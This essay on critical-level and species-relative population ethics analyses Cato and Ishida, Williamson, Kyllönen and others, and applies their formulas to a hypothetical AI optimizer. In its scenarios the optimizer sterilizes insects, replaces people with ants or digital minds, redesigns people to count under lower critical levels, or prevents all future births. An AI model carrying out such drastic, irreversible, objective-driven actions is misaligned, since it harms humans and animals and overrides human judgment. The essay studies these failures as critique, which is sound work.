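Whether ants have good lives also makes no practical difference unless the level is very close to an ant's welfare. With c at 10, an ant with a welfare of 0.001 contributes −9.999, and an ant with a welfare of −0.001 contributes −10.001. A total utilitarian would count the first ant as a gain and the second as a loss. Sebo gives the example of climate change, which might lead to more small animals and fewer large ones, so its overall short-term effect might depend on whether small animals have good lives. With a shared level of 10, that question needs no answer, because more small animals lower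 the sum either way.

It also has little reason to improve their lives. Raising an ant's welfare from −0.001 to 0.001 turns a bad life into a good one, but adds only 0.002 to the sum. Preventing the ant's birth adds 5,000 times as much. A total utilitarian who thought that most insects suffer would also want fewer insects, but would change their mind if they learned that insects enjoy life, or if someone found a cheap way to help them.

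A lifetime level gives the optimizer no reason to kill an ant that will never reproduce, because killing it doesn't undo the subtraction. It does give a reason to kill a queen, because her death prevents the births of all the workers she would have produced. The earlier conclusion that a lifetime level gives no motive for killing therefore doesn't hold for animals whose offspring would be below the level. The optimizer would sterilize the queen instead if that took no more resources than killing her.

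People depend on insects for pollination and healthy soil, so an optimizer with limited abilities might harm us by removing them. A more capable optimizer could build replacements first. Once no ants were breeding, it could return to creating people, or whatever other kind of being scored highest. But if it had to choose between preventing ant births and keeping humanity alive, preventing ant births would produce a far higher total.

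### Does a tiny amount of welfare count?

We might try to avoid these results by denying that tiny amounts of welfare add up to something important. Lohmar considers the principle that no number of tiny benefits can outweigh a vastly larger one. This would explain the common intuition that we should save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. It would also imply that no benefit to insects, however many there are, could outweigh a human life.

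Lohmar rejects the principle by imagining beings who can gain far more from life than we can. Saving a human life would be a tiny benefit compared with saving one of theirs. The principle therefore implies that we should save one of these beings rather than any number of people, which he thinks is clearly wrong.

Even if the principle were correct, it wouldn't help a supporter of a shared level. When the optimizer prevents an ant's birth, the sum rises by almost 10, because the level is the same for an ant as for a person. That increase isn't tiny, and it isn't a benefit to the ant, which never exists, so the principle gives no reason to ignore it.

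Lohmar's imaginary beings also show how much the result depends on who sets the level. A level of 10 is one eighth of the welfare of a good human life. If a good life for these beings had a welfare of 1,000,000 and they used the same proportion, they would set the level at 125,000. Every human life, however happy, would then make the world worse. An optimizer that followed their level would try to stop humans from having children, much as one that followed our level would try to stop ants from reproducing.

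### What we know about small animals

The most detailed estimates of how much animals can feel come from the research organization Rethink Priorities. O'Brien reports that its researchers identified 96 measurable traits that might indicate how intensely an animal feels pleasure and pain, then looked for evidence of them in several farmed species. Assuming hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, they estimated welfare ranges, the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience at any moment. Their estimates were slightly over half the human range for pigs and a third for chickens. They also tentatively found that no vertebrate they studied had more than twice the range of any other. They had no estimate for mice, so the figure of a quarter is O'Brien's own assumption.

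These estimates are for a single moment, but the critical level applies to a whole life. Lohmar defines welfare ranges over a lifetime and calls a species low-welfare if its range is several orders of magnitude smaller than ours, for example less than 0.1% of it. He thinks many species qualify, especially invertebrates, if they have any welfare at all. They live much shorter lives, their simpler brains may limit how intensely they feel, and they can't enjoy things like scientific understanding.

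O'Brien's mouse feels a quarter as intensely as a person, but its lifetime welfare is only 1/160 of a person's. Suppose a dog feels half as intensely as we do and is happy for thirteen years. Its lifetime welfare is then 6.5 on our scale, so with a critical level of 10, the dog contributes −3.5. The theory would count its birth as a loss, even if its owners gave it the best life they could. An animal that feels half as intensely as we do has to live for at least twenty years to reach 10.

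Most small animals live too briefly to reach the level. *Counting animals* (abrahamrowe and mal_graham, 2026) uses simple population models of animals with very different life histories to estimate how many of each kind die in a year and how many days they live in total. Dividing the days by the deaths gives the average lifespan. The last column of the table shows what lifetime welfare would be if every day were as good for the animal as a good day is for a person.

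| Animal | Deaths per year for each adult alive | Average lifespan in days | Lifetime welfare if each day matched a good human day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songbirds and other perching birds | 3.6 | 206 | 0.56 |
| Wild Pacific salmon | 28 | 114 | 0.31 |
| Grasshoppers | 25 | 21 | 0.06 |
| Harvester ants (workers) | 4 | 125 | 0.34 |
| Aphids | 800 | 4.5 | 0.01 |

Every figure in the last column is far below 10, even though it rests on an extremely generous assumption. Better evidence about how intensely insects feel is therefore unlikely to raise them above the critical level. But these figures are averages, and a few birds live long enough to score much higher.

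The population figures are uncertain. abrahamrowe and mal_graham explain that one widely cited study has a median estimate of 50.5 billion wild birds and a mean of 428 billion. Insect counts are often harder to interpret, because researchers may catch and weigh insects without counting individuals, and it isn't always clear whether the young are included. But only an enormous error in the totals would change the sign of the sum. If there were only a thousandth as many ants as usually estimated, they would still subtract 360 times what people add.

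### Births matter, not standing numbers

An estimated 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any one time. But the critical level is subtracted once for each life, so the relevant number is how many animals are born over the whole period.

In a stable population, births equal deaths. If all ants resembled the harvester ants in the table, about 80 quadrillion would be born each year, and they would subtract 8 × 10¹⁷ from the total. If people live eighty years, a stable population of eight billion has 100 million births a year, which add 7 billion. On these figures, the ants subtract more than 100 million times what the people add, instead of 360,000 times.

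The problem applies to birds as well as insects. abrahamrowe and mal_graham estimate that about 165 billion birds die each year if we count from hatching, compared with about 20 billion if we count only adults. If each hatchling needed to replace those 165 billion subtracts nearly 10, the total subtracted is about 1.6 trillion a year, more than 200 times what human births add.

Counting births instead of days also changes which species matter most. In a year, a population with 500 million adult aphids lives through about 1.8 trillion days, and one with 500 million adult salmon lives through about 1.6 trillion. A total utilitarian who thought a day was worth the same to each would give the two populations about the same importance. But 400 billion aphids are born that year and only 14 billion salmon, so with a critical level of 10, the amount subtracted for the aphids is almost thirty times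 as large.

The result also depends on when a life begins. Many young animals die within days of hatching, so if they become sentient a little before hatching, the number of lives may be much higher. This hardly matters under total utilitarianism, because a few hours of faint experience add almost nothing, but with a shared critical level each of those brief lives subtracts almost 10.

### Beings that are barely sentient

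A life without any experiences has a welfare of zero. If the formula included such lives, each tree and bacterium would contribute −10, which no supporter of the theory intends. The sum presumably covers only beings that can have experiences, but then the contribution jumps at the boundary. If one worm has a single faint sensation and an otherwise identical worm has none, the first contributes almost −10 and the second contributes nothing.

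Total utilitarianism has no such jump, because a barely sentient being contributes almost nothing. A shared level creates one, so designers have to determine very precisely which beings are sentient, one of the hardest questions about consciousness. Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, describes insects as "extremely numerous and plausibly sentient". That degree of confidence may be enough for someone deciding whether to treat insects with more care, but an optimizer has to assign each ant a value of either almost −10 or zero.

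So far we have assumed that the optimizer knows everyone's welfare. A real optimizer would have to work with probabilities, which makes the problem worse. In what Sebo calls Pascal's bugging, a huge population of beings outweighs everyone else, even though each being is very unlikely to be sentient and would have very little welfare if it were. The name alludes to Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's story about a mugger who promises ever larger rewards until even a tiny chance of getting them seems worth taking.

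Sebo's example is nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each. He cites an estimate that Earth has between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, of which nematodes may have about a third. The lower figure implies roughly 10²⁰ nematodes. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient and, if it is, a lifetime welfare of one millionth.

| | Expected contribution of nematodes | Contribution of 8 billion people at 80 |
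|---|---|---|
| Shared level of 0 | +10⁸ | +6.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Shared level of 10 | −10¹⁵ | +5.6 × 10¹¹ |

With a critical level of zero, people matter about 6,400 times as much as the nematodes, so a total utilitarian could ignore the nematodes in this case. With a level of 10, the nematodes matter about 1,800 times as much as people, because the optimizer multiplies the small chance that they are sentient by almost 10 instead of by one millionth. People would matter more only if that chance were below about one in 1.8 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so confident that nematodes are not sentient.

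One response, which Sebo mentions, is to ignore very small probabilities. Designers would then have to choose a cut-off, and their choice would determine whether the optimizer worked mainly to improve human lives or to stop worms from breeding.

### Minimal digital minds

The same rule applies to artificial minds, if any of them are sentient. O'Brien suggests that digital minds could produce welfare more efficiently than biological ones. He also thinks simple animal minds would probably be easier to reproduce on a computer than human minds, so a total utilitarian engineer would create digital animals instead of digital people. Suppose a simple digital mind has a welfare of 1 and uses 0.00001 units of resource. It contributes 100,000 per unit of resource if the critical level is zero, and −900,000 if the critical level is 10.

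The level doesn't keep the optimizer from replacing people with digital minds. If a more complex digital mind has a welfare of 20 and uses 0.001 units, it contributes 10,000 per unit when c is 10, compared with 0.875 for a person. Sebo expects that the best future population for a utilitarian will probably have either far more beings, each much smaller than us, or far fewer, each much larger. A shared level makes the second more likely, because subtracting 10 barely changes the contribution of a being with a welfare of 1,000,000.

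Digital minds also make it harder to count lives. A simple program that runs continuously for a hundred years might count as one life. If its operators restart it every morning without its memories, it might count as 36,500 lives. With a critical level of 10, the optimizer would then subtract 365,000 instead of 10, even though the total welfare could be the same in both cases. The designers of a critical-level optimizer would therefore need to decide where one life ends and the next begins, which a total utilitarian wouldn't have to do.

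### Counting sub-level lives as zero

Nearly all of these problems arise from subtracting value for lives that are good for the animals living them. The obvious fix is the rule mentioned earlier. It counts lives with negative welfare at that welfare, lives between zero and the critical level as zero, and lives above the level at their excess over it.

If all 20 quadrillion ants have slightly positive lives, their contribution is now zero, so the optimizer gains nothing by creating more ants or by preventing their births. The repair works in this respect, and the optimizer still creates people instead of mice because an ordinary mouse contributes nothing.

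But the repair works only if hardly any of these lives are bad. Suppose that 99% of ants have a welfare of 0.1 and the other 1% have a welfare of −0.01. The happy ants add nothing to the total, while the 200 trillion unhappy ones subtract 2 trillion, more than three times what eight billion people add. The optimizer would rank a world without ants above this one, even though the happy ants' combined welfare is nearly a thousand times the unhappy ants' combined deficit. O'Brien finds it plausible that most wild animals have bad lives, and Sebo notes that many small species produce large numbers of young that soon die. If they are right, the number of small animals again dominates the total.

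For animals and people who already exist, the repair has the drawback noted earlier, that raising lifetime welfare from 1 to 9 counts for nothing. Lowering it from 9 to 1 also counts for nothing, so the optimizer could take almost everything from a person at 9 to give someone at 80 a trivial benefit. It could let a dog with a potential welfare of 6.5 die young, or neglect it for years, as long as its life was not bad overall. The original formula counts all of these losses in full.

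The repaired rule can also favour inequality that lowers total welfare. Two people with welfare 9 each contribute nothing. If one rises to 11 and the other falls to 0, they contribute 1, although their total welfare has dropped from 18 to 11. This is the anti-egalitarian conclusion that Arrhenius wanted to avoid, and the original formula avoids it.

Designers could try to fix this by counting the birth of a being below the critical level as zero but counting any later change in its welfare in full. The optimizer would then have a reason to set lives on a bad course so that it can improve them. It would gain nothing by creating a mouse that will have a welfare of 9, but it would gain 8 by creating a mouse on course for a welfare of 1 and then changing the plan so that the mouse reaches 9, even though the mouse has the same life in both cases.

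### Should an AI system give animals moral weight?

The examples so far assume that we can measure the welfare of ants and people on a common scale. One argument in AI alignment starts from a different assumption and concludes that the values of the first AI system far more capable than people shouldn't give animals moral weight of their own.

Suppose the designers treat an ant's best possible life as equal in value to a person's. There are about 2.5 million ants for every person, so the ants' combined interests would outweigh ours. The resources that support one person could instead support roughly ten million ants. An AI system that maximized total value would therefore replace people with ants, and then replace the ants with something even smaller. If its designers had forbidden it to let any species die out, it might keep about a hundred people.

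Giving more weight to animals with more complex brains may not stop small animals from outweighing people in total. A person has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and an ant has around 10⁸. If moral weight is proportional to the logarithm of that number, a person gets 14 and an ant gets 8. All the ants together still have more than a million times the weight of all the people.

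A shared critical level doesn't change this result if the designers keep the same scale. If an ant's best life counts as 80, the same as a person's, both are equally far above a critical level of 10, but the ant needs only a ten-millionth of the resources, so the optimizer fills the world with ants. If the designers use a common scale that accounts for short lives and faint feelings, ants' lives fall below 10 and the optimizer tries to eliminate them. Whether the optimizer maximizes the number of ants or tries to eliminate them therefore depends on how its designers compare welfare across species, which is the part of the theory with the least evidence.

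One possible way to keep the species in balance is to make an animal's moral weight proportional to the resources it needs. Each species then yields the same value per unit of resource, so the AI system can't increase total value by replacing one with another. Proponents of the argument admit that there is no moral reason for this weighting apart from the result. The balance is also fragile. If the designers overestimate what one species needs by 1%, that species gets slightly too much weight per unit of resource, and the optimizer might give it all the resources.

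A commenter who described himself as a friend of ants replied that caring about ants doesn't mean wanting more of them. Existing ants gain nothing if someone creates another quadrillion. This is close to the view of Blackorby and colleagues that nobody benefits from coming into existence. It is a good objection to the claim that ants should replace us for the ants' sake, but it doesn't settle which beings an optimizer should create. Critical-level theorists answer that question with the same kind of sum.

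Another reply is that an AI system should act on what people want, and that people care about animals. Most of us dislike cruelty, so animals would have some protection even if they had no weight of their own. The argument leads to much the same conclusion, that animals should count to the extent that people care about them, at least until a society has the technology to look after all of them safely. This avoids both the world full of ants and the campaign against them, but it leaves animals dependent on our sympathy, which is strongest for large, furry species and very weak for insects. Supporters of a competing proposal want an AI system to consider the interests of all sentient beings directly, because they think leaving out animals and digital minds could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale.

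In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization" in favour of insects or AI systems. They acknowledge that some people will find this absurd enough to reject the principles. A supporter of a shared level can say that their theory, at least, never recommends replacing people with ordinary ants, but an optimizer following it would still give ants priority over people, in order to prevent lives that may be good for the ants.

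## Can each species have its own critical level?

With a shared critical level of 10, even the happiest dog lowers the sum, and the optimizer favors a world without ants. An obvious response is to set a level suited to each species. If the level for dogs were 1, a dog with a welfare of 6.5 would add 5.5 to the sum instead of subtracting 3.5.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson formulated this version of the theory, and Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, work out its consequences. Suppose there are only humans and mice. If c₁ is the level for humans and c₂ the level for mice, the value of a population is

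V = Σ (w − c₁) + Σ (w − c₂),

where the first sum runs over all the humans and the second over all the mice. Each further species adds another sum with its own level. We can call these species-relative levels.

A mouse's welfare counts as much as a person's even if mice have a lower critical level. Raising either one's welfare by 0.1 adds 0.1 to V. Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) applied critical-level utilitarianism to meat production and animal experiments, and gave the well-being of humans and other animals equal weight. Someone can accept equal weight and still think the levels differ, because a level matters only when we are deciding how many animals will exist.

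The three economists think the human level should be higher because people lead what they call integrated lives. We care about our past and future, and they believe that mice, rats and fish don't. They find it natural to require more of a human life before counting its existence as an improvement. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, also assumes a higher level for humans, but on the grounds that a human life usually lasts long enough to accumulate far more welfare.

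### Williamson's dilemma

Williamson argues that the theory fails whichever kind of level its supporters choose. If they choose a shared level, they misjudge animals in the ways we have seen. He adds in a footnote that a shared level can rank many human lives with positive welfare below the lives of a few tortured animals. With a level of 10, for example, one mouse at −1 contributes −11, while ten people at 8.8 contribute −12.

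He treats this as the ordinary sadistic conclusion with animals included, but species-relative levels make it worse. If the level for mice is 0.1, the tortured mouse contributes only −1.1, while a single person at 8.8 still contributes −1.2. The theory therefore ranks adding one tortured mouse above adding one person whose life is worth living. With a single level, suffering lives could outrank good ones only if there were more of the good lives.

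His main objections to species-relative levels are that they can lead to two other conclusions. One, which he calls the animal repugnant conclusion, is that for any human population, however large and happy, some larger population of animals with lives barely worth living is better. This follows if the animals' level is zero. With a human level of 10, ten billion people at a welfare of 80 score 700 billion. If the level for ants is zero and each ant has a welfare of 0.001, just over 700 trillion ants would score more, and Earth already has nearly thirty times that many.

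If the critical level for humans is well above the level for insects, the "flipped" repugnant conclusion follows, which is that, in Williamson's words, "a single mayfly is better than a large human civilisation". Suppose the level is 10 for humans and 0.0001 for mayflies. One mayfly with a welfare of 0.0002 contributes 0.0001. Ten billion people with a welfare of 9.9 each fall 0.1 short of the human level, so together they contribute −1 billion.

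The human level causes most of the problem in this example. An empty world also outranks those ten billion people, and it would under a shared level of 10 too. Species-relative levels can change the ranking when there are few people. One person at 9.9 outranks the mayfly by almost 10 under a shared level of 10, but ranks below it under species-relative levels, despite having 49,500 times its welfare.

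### Avoiding one conclusion brings another

Cato and Ishida show that Williamson's animal repugnant conclusion depends on the animals' level being zero. But a positive level leads to a different problem, which they call the animal sadistic conclusion, that one human life of negative welfare can be better than any sufficiently large population of animals whose lives are worth living. They prove that if the human and animal levels differ and neither is negative, the theory avoids the animal repugnant conclusion if and only if it implies the animal sadistic one.

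The proof comes down to what happens to an animal whose life is barely good.

1. If the animals' level is zero, every such animal adds something to the sum. Enough of them outweigh any human population, so the animal repugnant conclusion follows. They also always outrank a miserable human, who subtracts from the sum, so the animal sadistic conclusion doesn't follow.
2. If the animals' level is positive, we can pick a welfare between zero and that level. Every animal at that welfare subtracts from the sum. No number of them can outrank a flourishing human population, so the theory avoids the animal repugnant conclusion. But enough of them subtract more than one miserable human does, so the animal sadistic conclusion follows.

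For example, suppose the critical level is 10 for humans and 0.1 for mice. A person with welfare −50 contributes −60, and a mouse with welfare 0.05 contributes −0.05, so more than 1,200 mildly contented mice rank below one person in agony.

Cato and Ishida also restate the flipped conclusion so that it applies to theories without fixed levels. In their version, a single mayfly outranks every sufficiently large human population at some welfare higher than the mayfly's. The theory avoids this only if the critical level for humans is zero. If that level is positive, people just below it subtract from the sum, and enough of them subtract more than any single insect could. If it is zero, people at any positive welfare add to the sum, and enough of them outrank the mayfly. Cato and Ishida don't think this version is very repugnant, since it requires only that some such case exists. But setting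 the human level at zero to avoid it brings back Parfit's original problem.

| Human level | Animal level | Repugnant conclusion among humans | Animal repugnant | Animal sadistic | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | 0.1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | 12 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0.1 | yes | no | yes | no |

The second row is weaker than it looks, because enough mice at 0.11 can outrank an excellent human population, even though no number of mice at 0.05 can. Cato and Ishida therefore define a strong animal repugnant conclusion, in which there is some positive welfare level above which enough animals will always outrank the people, however happy the people are and even if the animals have lower welfare. In the ant example, raising the ants' critical level from zero to 0.0005 only doubles the number of ants required, to 1.4 quadrillion.

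They present this as a problem for theories that set the human level well above the animals', and as a reason to consider the reverse. But their formal definition applies to every row of the table. Even if the level for mice is 12, enough mice at 12.1 will outrank any human population. A high level can still put the required welfare out of an animal's reach, and an ordinary mouse can't get near 12.

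Giving human welfare extra weight doesn't avoid the dilemma either. Cato and Ishida consider a formula in which each person contributes H × (√w − √c₁) instead of w − c₁, where H is a number larger than one. If H is 100 and the human critical level is 10, ten billion people with welfare 80 score about 5.8 trillion. If the ants' critical level is zero, it takes 5.8 quadrillion ants with welfare 0.001 to outrank them, still fewer than Earth has. Their proofs cover any increasing transformation of welfare with diminishing returns, and the transformation can differ between species.

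### Should the animal level be the higher one?

Cato and Ishida doubt that the human level should be higher at all. They argue that the integration and length of human lives don't settle the matter, because a biological fact can't tell us which lives are good to add without a moral premise. They think the premise that fits best is a form of perfectionism, the view that exercising the capacities characteristic of one's kind is valuable. On this view, because people are capable of so much, a human life would have to reach a high level of welfare before its existence was good for the world.

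Cato and Ishida test this premise by imagining the Eloi, human beings with much weaker cognitive capacities than ours, whose name comes from H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. According to the perfectionist premise, the Eloi should have a lower critical level than we do. If theirs is 2 and ours is 10, adding an Eloi at a welfare of 5 improves the world by 3, while adding one of us at 5 makes it worse by 5. Cato and Ishida find this very implausible. If we value developed capacities, a being with fewer of them shouldn't be the better addition when both lives are equally good for those who live them.

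If a person's welfare is 5, that figure already includes any frustration or regret they feel. A defender could still say that 5 is a disappointing life for a person and a fine one for an Eloi, so only the person's life involves a loss. They would then have to hold that unused potential is bad even when it makes nobody's life worse, which is a strange claim in a theory based on welfare.

The Eloi argument is good evidence against a lower level for animals but much weaker evidence for a higher one, because a shared level also treats the Eloi and us alike. Cato and Ishida set the shared level aside and tentatively favour a higher level for animals, accepting the animal sadistic conclusion that follows. They admit that this may sound speciesist.

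Raising the critical level for ants from the shared 10 to 12 would be a mistake if the optimizer's world already contains ants. Each ant born would then subtract almost 12 instead of almost 10, which would make the optimizer's existing reason to stop ants breeding about a fifth stronger.

### Impartiality between species

According to a theorem in the three economists' 2005 book, which Cato and Ishida restate, every species has the same critical level if a theory satisfies existence independence, has critical levels, and is fully impartial between species. Full impartiality means that replacing a person with a mouse of the same lifetime welfare never makes a population better or worse. Anyone who wants different levels therefore has to give up either existence independence or full impartiality.

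Suppose the critical level for humans is 10. By definition, adding a person at welfare level 10 leaves the world equally good. Full impartiality implies that replacing that person with a mouse at level 10 also leaves it equally good. So adding a mouse at level 10 to the original population leaves the world equally good, which means the critical level for mice is also 10.

The theorem depends on replacing a person with a mouse. Cato and Ishida illustrate impartiality with a milder change, in which an existing person and an existing mouse exchange welfare levels. That exchange alone wouldn't require the two species to have the same critical level. If a person at 80 and a mouse at 0.2 swapped welfare levels, total welfare and the number of members of each species would stay the same, so V would be unchanged whatever the two critical levels were.

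If impartiality applies only within each species, the earlier argument from existence independence to a fixed critical level works for each species separately. Each species therefore has a constant level, but the levels can differ between species.

Supporters of different levels might reply that they care about capacities, and that species is only a rough guide to them. This answers the charge that they favour humans as such, but their view still isn't fully impartial, since the ranking depends on something besides welfare. It also implies that levels should differ between people, whose capacities vary too, which raises the case of the Eloi again. Williamson considers the extreme case, in which every individual has a separate level, and rejects it as unsustainable.

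### What the optimizer would create

The optimizer still creates the kind with the highest (w − c)/r, but c is now that kind's own level. With a human level of 10, the person in the earlier example still contributes 0.875 per unit of resource. The contribution of the mouse, which has a welfare of 0.2 and uses 0.01 units of resource, depends on the mouse level.

| Mouse level | Mouse's contribution per unit | The optimizer creates |
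|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | mice |
| 0.025 | 17.5 | mice |
| 0.1 | 10 | mice |
| 0.192 | 0.8 | people |

If the critical level for mice is 0.1, the mouse yields more than eleven times as much as the person, which is essentially O'Brien's world of mice again.

In the second row of the table, the human level of 10 is one eighth of the welfare of a good human life, and the mouse level of 0.025 is one eighth of the welfare of a good mouse life. If we set every species' level in this proportion, each being contributes seven eighths of its welfare. Every species' yield per unit of resource then falls by one eighth, and the species stay in the same order as with no critical level. This is the most natural way to make the levels fair to each species, but it means they have no effect on which species the optimizer chooses.

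For the optimizer to prefer people to mice, the critical level for mice has to be above about 0.191, which is more than 95% of the welfare of a good mouse life. Any mouse whose life was even slightly worse than a good one would then count as a loss. The designers could instead multiply human contributions by a constant. A factor of 12 would be enough here, but their only reason for choosing it would be that it produced the result they wanted, and an animal more efficient than the mouse would require a larger factor.

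Species-relative levels don't solve the problem of existing insects either. Suppose each of the 20 quadrillion ants alive has a welfare of 0.001. If the level for ants is 0.0005, they add 10 trillion to the sum, about 18 times what eight billion people with a welfare of 80 add, and the optimizer has a strong reason to breed ants. If the level is 0.0015, they subtract 10 trillion, and the optimizer has a strong reason to sterilize them. Nobody knows how to choose between those two levels, which differ by only one thousandth.

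### Designing beings on the boundary

Cato and Ishida assume a fixed list of species. An optimizer that can design beings could add species to the list and would have an incentive to do so. The argument below is an inference from the formula, and no one has proved it.

If the critical level is 10 for humans and 0.1 for mice, a being that counts as a mouse contributes 9.9 more than an otherwise identical being that counts as human. The optimizer would therefore look for the easiest way to make a being count as a mouse. If the designers had defined species by ancestry or DNA, the optimizer might build people from modified mouse cells. The same life, with a welfare of 5, would subtract 5 from the total if it counted as human and add 4.9 if it counted as a mouse.

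A definition based on integrated lives would be harder to cheat but more dangerous. The optimizer could create people who don't care about their past or future, and who therefore qualify for the lower critical level. It would gain from this as long as the change reduced each person's welfare by less than 9.9 units. A person with a welfare of 80 contributes 70, while someone at 75 who lives entirely in the present contributes 74.9. The optimizer would therefore prefer to fill the world with people of the second kind, although each of them is worse off than the person they replace.

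The designers could remove the sharp line by letting the critical level rise smoothly with a being's capacities. This would prevent the sudden gain of 9.9 from a trivial change. But the optimizer would still have an incentive to simplify a mind whenever removing some capacity lowers the level by more than it lowers welfare. Digital minds belong to no species, so the designers would also need a rule for assigning levels to kinds of being that don't exist yet.

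### Absolute priority for humans

Another response is to stop trading human lives against animal lives. Cato and Ishida formulate a view that ranks populations by the critical-level sum for humans and uses the sum for animals only to break exact ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first is the same.

This avoids both animal conclusions. Any human population with a positive sum outranks any number of animals, because a population of animals alone has a human sum of zero. One miserable human has a negative human sum and so ranks below any number of animals with good lives.

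Under this view, animal welfare would hardly ever affect a precise optimizer's decisions, because it would almost never find two options with exactly equal human sums. The optimizer would accept the torture of every animal on Earth to raise one person's welfare from 80 to 80.001.

The human critical level also produces a result that is bad for both humans and animals. Suppose one option contains only a single person, with welfare of 9.9, and the other contains no people and a trillion animals in agony. With a human level of 10, the first option has a human sum of −0.1 and the second has a human sum of zero, so the view ranks the second option higher regardless of how much the animals suffer. Setting the human level at zero would prevent this but bring back the repugnant conclusion among humans.

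Cato and Ishida focus on the charge that the view is speciesist. They reply that it need not cover every animal. Absolute priority over whales may be wrong, but they think priority over insects might be justifiable. They also point out that species-relative levels invite the same charge, since a human and an animal with equal welfare then contribute different amounts. They leave open which view is more speciesist, and add that nobody has found a theory without some unacceptable implication, even for humans alone. In the later journal version, *Multi-species Population Ethics with Critical Levels* (2024), Ishida still counts speciesism as a problem for lexical priority.

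Restricting the priority to insects means drawing a line somewhere among the animals. O'Brien describes a chain that starts with a million happy people, moves to two million chimpanzees each more than half as happy, then to four million dogs, and eventually to trillions of barely sentient oysters. An animal just above the line would have absolute priority over a very similar one just below it. An optimizer could breed or build the animals in between, so the line would matter in practice.

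Parfit gave priority to certain goods rather than to a species. In a 2016 paper he considered whether enormous numbers of early sentient animals, with slight pleasures like those of lizards basking in the sun, could be better than many people with the best human lives. He rejected this conclusion because he thought the best things in human life are better than any amount of such pleasures. This view isn't speciesist in itself, since any animal capable of those goods would count equally.

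In *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, Kyllönen reports that critics doubt both that such superiority is justified and that it avoids the repugnant conclusion. Kyllönen also discusses the philosopher Clare Palmer's worry that, if complex minds matter most, we could make up for the extinction of wild species by breeding more complex animals, or more people. An optimizer that controlled who existed would have strong reason to do this, leaving little room for animals with simpler minds, such as lizards.

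### Thresholds of flourishing

Kyllönen proposes an alternative based on sufficientarianism, the view that what matters morally is whether individuals have enough. In this proposal, each species has a threshold t for a flourishing life of its own kind. A life with welfare w below t contributes w − t, making the population worse by the amount it falls short, and any other life contributes zero.

The thresholds reflect psychological capacities, so an elephant's is higher than a lizard's. Kyllönen follows the philosopher Shelly Kagan in using species as a stand-in for capacities. Because good lives add no value, this optimizer would have no reason to fill the world with mice or to replace wild species with more sophisticated ones.

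A second threshold applies to whole populations. Many animals need companions or mates to flourish, so when a population becomes too small, its members fall below their individual thresholds. Kyllönen compares this with the minimum viable population in conservation biology, which is commonly the size that gives a population more than a 95% chance of surviving for a hundred years. If a tiger kills a gazelle in a healthy herd, only that gazelle falls below its threshold. If gazelles are already scarce, its death also harms the others' prospects, and protecting them from predators may be justified. Before interfering, we would have to consider the tigers, which also fall below their threshold if they starve.

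The philosopher Robert Huseby raised two objections to sufficientarianism that Kyllönen accepts as drawbacks. The first is that, since lives above the threshold add no value, two happy lizards are as good as billions of joyful people. The second is that the lizards are better if one of those people is slightly below the human threshold. Kyllönen and Huseby think these implications are no worse than those of total utilitarianism, which can rank a vast population of elephants, most with barely good lives and many in misery, above a population of people who are all doing very well.

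Kyllönen suggests that the practical lesson of the lizard case is to help the person who falls short, not to admire the lizards. That is sensible advice for people, but an optimizer carries out the highest-ranked option, and here no population can score above zero. An empty world scores zero. So does any world in which everyone flourishes, but that is much harder to achieve and might not last. If an optimizer could prevent every future birth, that would be the simplest way to guarantee a perfect score for future lives.

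The optimizer would eliminate small animals first. Kyllönen argues that the huge number of insects that die young isn't such a large problem, because an insect can't fall far below an insect's threshold. Whether that's right depends on how many insects there are and how far each falls short. If 20 quadrillion ants each fall short by 0.0005, their combined shortfall is 10 trillion. That is 500 times the combined shortfall of a billion people who each fall 20 below the human threshold, which is 20 billion. The ants' total would be smaller than the people's only if the average ant fell short by less than a millionth.

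Kyllönen also acknowledges Sebo's warning that we tend to underestimate what animals are capable of, which could make their thresholds too low. Raising the ants' threshold to correct this mistake would increase their shortfall and, perversely, give this optimizer more reason to prevent their births, unless it could improve their lives by the same amount.

The threshold for populations doesn't protect a species from a planned extinction, because falling below it matters only through the effects on individuals. A shrinking herd of gazelles, for example, is bad because its remaining members do worse. If the optimizer sterilized the gazelles or the tigers and cared for the last ones well, none of them would fall short, and no later members would exist to do so. Kyllönen allows that a sufficientarian might also value species for their own sake. That would give the optimizer a reason to keep some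 gazelles and tigers, but only if the designers decided how much suffering the survival of a species is worth.

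## What changes when the level is replaced by a range?

With a single critical level, adding a life just above it improves the world and adding one just below it makes the world worse, whether all species share the level or each has its own. Critical-range utilitarianism replaces the single level with an interval. Population X is better than population Y only if the sum of (w − c) is higher for X at every level c in the range. If X is ahead at some levels and Y at others, the two are incomparable, meaning neither is better and they aren't equally good.

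In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley (2022) compares one person at a welfare of 5 with three people at 2 each. At a critical level of 0, the three-person population is better, by 6 to 5. At a critical level of 4, the one-person population is better, by 1 to −6. If the range contains both levels, the populations are incomparable.

Comparing two populations only requires checking the two ends of the range, because the difference between their sums changes at a constant rate as c rises. When the populations are the same size, c cancels out and the theory ranks them by total welfare, as it does with a single level.

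*The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) traces the idea of a range to Blackorby and Donaldson's 1992 reply to Broome, who had objected that a single level is hard to identify and justify. A range also fits the intuition of neutrality, which Broome (2005) calls our most common intuition and says he shares. We saw that creating someone at level 30 and creating them at level 60 can't both be exactly as good as creating nobody, but both can be incomparable with creating nobody.

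### How a range avoids both conclusions

The table uses a range from −10 to 10.

| Populations compared | Sums at c = −10 | Sums at c = 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 80; 100 billion at 1 | 900 billion; 1,100 billion | 700 billion; −900 billion | incomparable |
| One person at −50; seven at 2 | −40; 84 | −60; −56 | the seven are better |
| One person at −50; eight at 2 | −40; 96 | −60; −64 | incomparable |
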